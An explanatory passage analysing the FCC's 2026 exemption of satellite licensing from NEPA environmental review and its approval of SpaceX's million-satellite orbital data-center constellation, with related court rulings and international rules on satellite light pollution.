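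Opponents reply that one million satellites cannot count as routine. Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026) addressed NEPA's application to SpaceX's plan in *Comment*, filed on 6 March. Dinah Bear is a former general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the act. In separate comments on the FCC's rules, she warned that the broad exclusion "seriously risks the agency overlooking effects that it has not ever considered". The FCC answered that decades of experience show its actions have little environmental impact. That argument is reasonable for radio towers, but nobody has experience with a million data centers in orbit.

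The FCC then largely settled the question for itself by voting on 30 September to cut back its environmental reviews (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*). The vote exempted satellite licensing (SatNews, 2026, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*). When the agency approved Starmind eight weeks later, it had already decided that no satellite constellation of any size needs an environmental study.

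### The FCC's arguments for the exemption

The September draft relies mainly on two arguments, one of which is about territory. When Congress amended NEPA in 2023, it excluded from the law decisions "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". The FCC reasons that space belongs to no country under the Outer Space Treaty, so the effects of licensing a satellite fall outside American jurisdiction.

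The word "entirely" poses a problem because the sunlight that satellites reflect also lands on Arizona and Hawaii. The FCC, adopting SpaceX's argument, answers that the immediate effect of a license is on the operation of satellites in space, and that light on the ground is a later, indirect consequence. The FCC cites an August 2026 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., about a gas project in Mozambique. The court held that the project's contribution to carbon emissions did not bring it under NEPA, even though those emissions would have indirect effects in the United States.

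Reflected sunlight seems a harder case for the FCC. A satellite's light travels straight from its panels to the ground, and astronomers can calculate where and when it will arrive, while carbon from Mozambique mixes with emissions from everywhere else before it affects anyone in America. The draft calls the claimed effects on the atmosphere vague and undefined. Even if that is true, it does not describe satellite brightness, for which there are thousands of published measurements.

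Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a country that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. The Secure World Foundation and others argued that American law therefore applies to American satellites. The FCC replied that "jurisdiction" in NEPA means territory only. The text of the NEPA amendment does not include that restriction, so a court would have to decide whether Congress intended it.

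The FCC also argues that it has too little control over the satellites for NEPA to apply. NEPA covers only actions over which an agency has substantial control and responsibility. The FCC assigns frequencies and sets some technical conditions, but the company designs the satellite and decides how to fly it. That is largely true for brightness, since SpaceX chooses the materials and the angle of the solar array. But the number of satellites and their orbits matter too, and the FCC controls both. In 2022, it licensed a quarter of the Starlink satellites that SpaceX had requested.

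In a footnote to the draft, the FCC says that it has evaluated the effects of satellites case by case under its public-interest powers, where appropriate, and has required applicants to address them. So even if NEPA does not apply, the agency has not given up the power to set conditions like those it placed on Starlink.

A NEPA challenge would face another obstacle. Researchers have calculated the losses in most detail for the Rubin Observatory, which is in Chile, though American taxpayers largely paid for it. To show an effect inside the United States, opponents would do better to rely on telescopes in Arizona and Hawaii, or on people who watch the sky from a national park.

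### The 2024 court ruling

DarkSky International, then called the International Dark-Sky Association, previously appealed the FCC's 2022 license for 7,500 Starlink satellites because the agency had not carried out an environmental review. The appeals court in Washington rejected the appeal on 12 July 2024. Rao (2024), writing for three judges in *International Dark-Sky Association, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, called the license "lawful and reasonably explained".

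The association did win on standing, the requirement that a party have something at stake before a court will hear its case. The satellite company Viasat had sued over an earlier Starlink license and lost because it lacked standing, but the judges accepted that the association's members would suffer real harm. One member, the astronomy professor James Lowenthal, had described how light pollution affected his research, his teaching and his enjoyment of the night sky. Astronomers who want to challenge Starmind could probably show similar harm.

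On the substance, the association lost because of the categorical exclusion. Courthouse News explained that the FCC had to require an assessment only if it found that the license might have a significant environmental effect. The FCC had found otherwise, and the judges accepted that finding. They reviewed only whether the FCC had acted reasonably and did not decide for themselves how much harm the satellites would do.

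That reasoning would be much harder to defend for a million data centers. The FCC's finding of no significant effect concerned 7,500 satellites, whose operator had to negotiate with the NSF about dimming them. Starmind could have 133 times as many, each several times larger, and published forecasts show severe losses at Rubin in twilight.

But the FCC no longer needs such a finding, because it now says that NEPA does not cover satellites. The 2024 Starlink ruling did not rest on that claim, so it gives neither side a precedent on whether NEPA applies. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer broadly to agencies on how deeply to study environmental effects, which favors the FCC. But in another case, decided two weeks before the Starlink ruling, it told judges to interpret laws themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. That favors the opponents if the case depends on the meaning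 of "jurisdiction".

### Reactions and the next steps

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, presented the approval as a way to extend America's lead in superintelligence. NPR's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) found both skepticism and alarm among scientists. Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026) reported that critics soon criticized the lack of an environmental review. Grossman's *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (2026) reported that Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental effects. The American Astronomical Society objected to the risk of collisions and the pollution from launches and reentries, as well as the effects on the sky.

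In early December, opponents could still challenge the order. FCC staff issued it under delegated authority, as its number, DA 26-1273, indicates. Opponents had 30 days, until late December, to ask the staff to reconsider the decision or the commissioners to review it. They must ask the commissioners for review before going to court.

A dispute over Reflect Orbital may show how the FCC will respond. Pirate Wires reports that DarkSky International and three other conservation groups have asked the FCC to reverse its July approval of the company's test mirror, partly on NEPA grounds. The mirror is a better test of the territorial argument than a data center, because its purpose is to send light to the ground.

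The FCC has not yet decided on Blue Origin's Project Sunrise. The agency's position on NEPA and astronomy would apply to the project's 51,600 satellites, and to those of Cowboy Space and Starcloud, as it does to SpaceX's. In April the Secure World Foundation (2026) told the FCC that the data-center applications were "a qualitative shift in the scale" of satellite constellations. It wants the agency to examine their combined effects on the sky. If the FCC continues to judge each application separately, no one will be required to calculate the combined light from all the satellites.

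The FCC can still act after approving a license. It can modify the license if it finds that this serves the public interest, and SpaceX will need a renewal after 15 years. A future commission could therefore ask for dimmer satellites. By then SpaceX might have many thousands in orbit, and a new rule would mostly help as SpaceX replaced them.

### Rules beyond the United States

Satellites licensed in Washington pass over every country, but other governments have few ways to influence them.

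| Rule or proposal | Whom it binds | What it requires on visible light |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | the countries that joined it | nothing specific |
| ITU Radio Regulations | ITU member countries | nothing; they cover radio only |
| EU Space Act | nobody yet; it would bind operators active in the EU | would require operators to limit light pollution |
| Work of the UN committee on outer space | nobody | voluntary guidance at most |
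| IAU recommendations | nobody | magnitude 7, stricter above 550 km |
| Dark Skies Impact Assessment | nobody; it is a proposal | would require a study before launch |

The United States and 117 other countries have joined the Outer Space Treaty. Each is responsible for its companies' activities in space and must authorize and supervise those activities. Under Article IX, a country must also consult other members before an activity that could harmfully interfere with those members' peaceful exploration or use of space. Chile, for example, could ask the United States for such talks, but lawyers disagree on whether a telescope on the ground is "exploring" space in the treaty's sense. Even if it is, the treaty requires only consultation. It sets no limit on brightness, and astronomers cannot enforce it themselves.

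The ITU's Radio Regulations are stricter because they bind member countries, as Rao noted. They protect certain frequencies for radio astronomy, but the ITU has no authority over reflected sunlight, so the regulations don't help optical observatories.

The proposed EU Space Act is the most promising of these routes because it could bind a foreign company directly. The European Commission published the proposal in June 2025, and its rules are meant to apply from 2030. They include requirements on light and radio pollution, and would cover operators from outside the EU that offer space services there. Every satellite in a dawn-dusk ring passes over the whole world, so SpaceX could not easily build separate satellites for Europe, and a European limit could benefit people everywhere.

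It is less clear whether the act would apply to Starmind. SpaceX could sell computing to European customers through Starlink, and the act's final definitions would determine whether that counts as a space service. EU governments and the European Parliament can also change or weaken the text before it becomes law.

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has more than 100 member countries and decides by consensus, so any member, including the United States, can block a proposal. In 2024 it agreed to discuss satellite constellations and astronomy every year from 2025 to 2029. The talks may produce common guidelines, which countries could then write into their own laws. By 2029, though, SpaceX may already be launching data centers in large numbers.

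The IAU has no authority over companies. Its magnitude-7 limit matters because regulators and companies can adopt it, as SpaceX and the NSF did when they made it a goal for Starlink. The limit would become binding if the FCC or another regulator made it a condition of a license.

Legal scholars have proposed a Dark Skies Impact Assessment to fill the gap that NEPA leaves. A company would have to study how its satellites would change the night sky, and how that would affect wildlife and cultures that use the stars, before a regulator decided on its application. No country has to adopt the proposal. Like NEPA, it would require companies to provide information but would not keep the sky dark unless regulators attached limits to it.

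Such an assessment would need the same design details as a NEPA study, and it should cover the whole constellation because limits on individual satellites don't limit their combined effect. Under the FCC's debris rule, a million satellites could each carry just under a 1 in 10,000 risk of hitting someone, yet together they would be expected to cause almost 100 casualties. A brightness limit for individual satellites would likewise not limit the constellation's total effect on the night sky.
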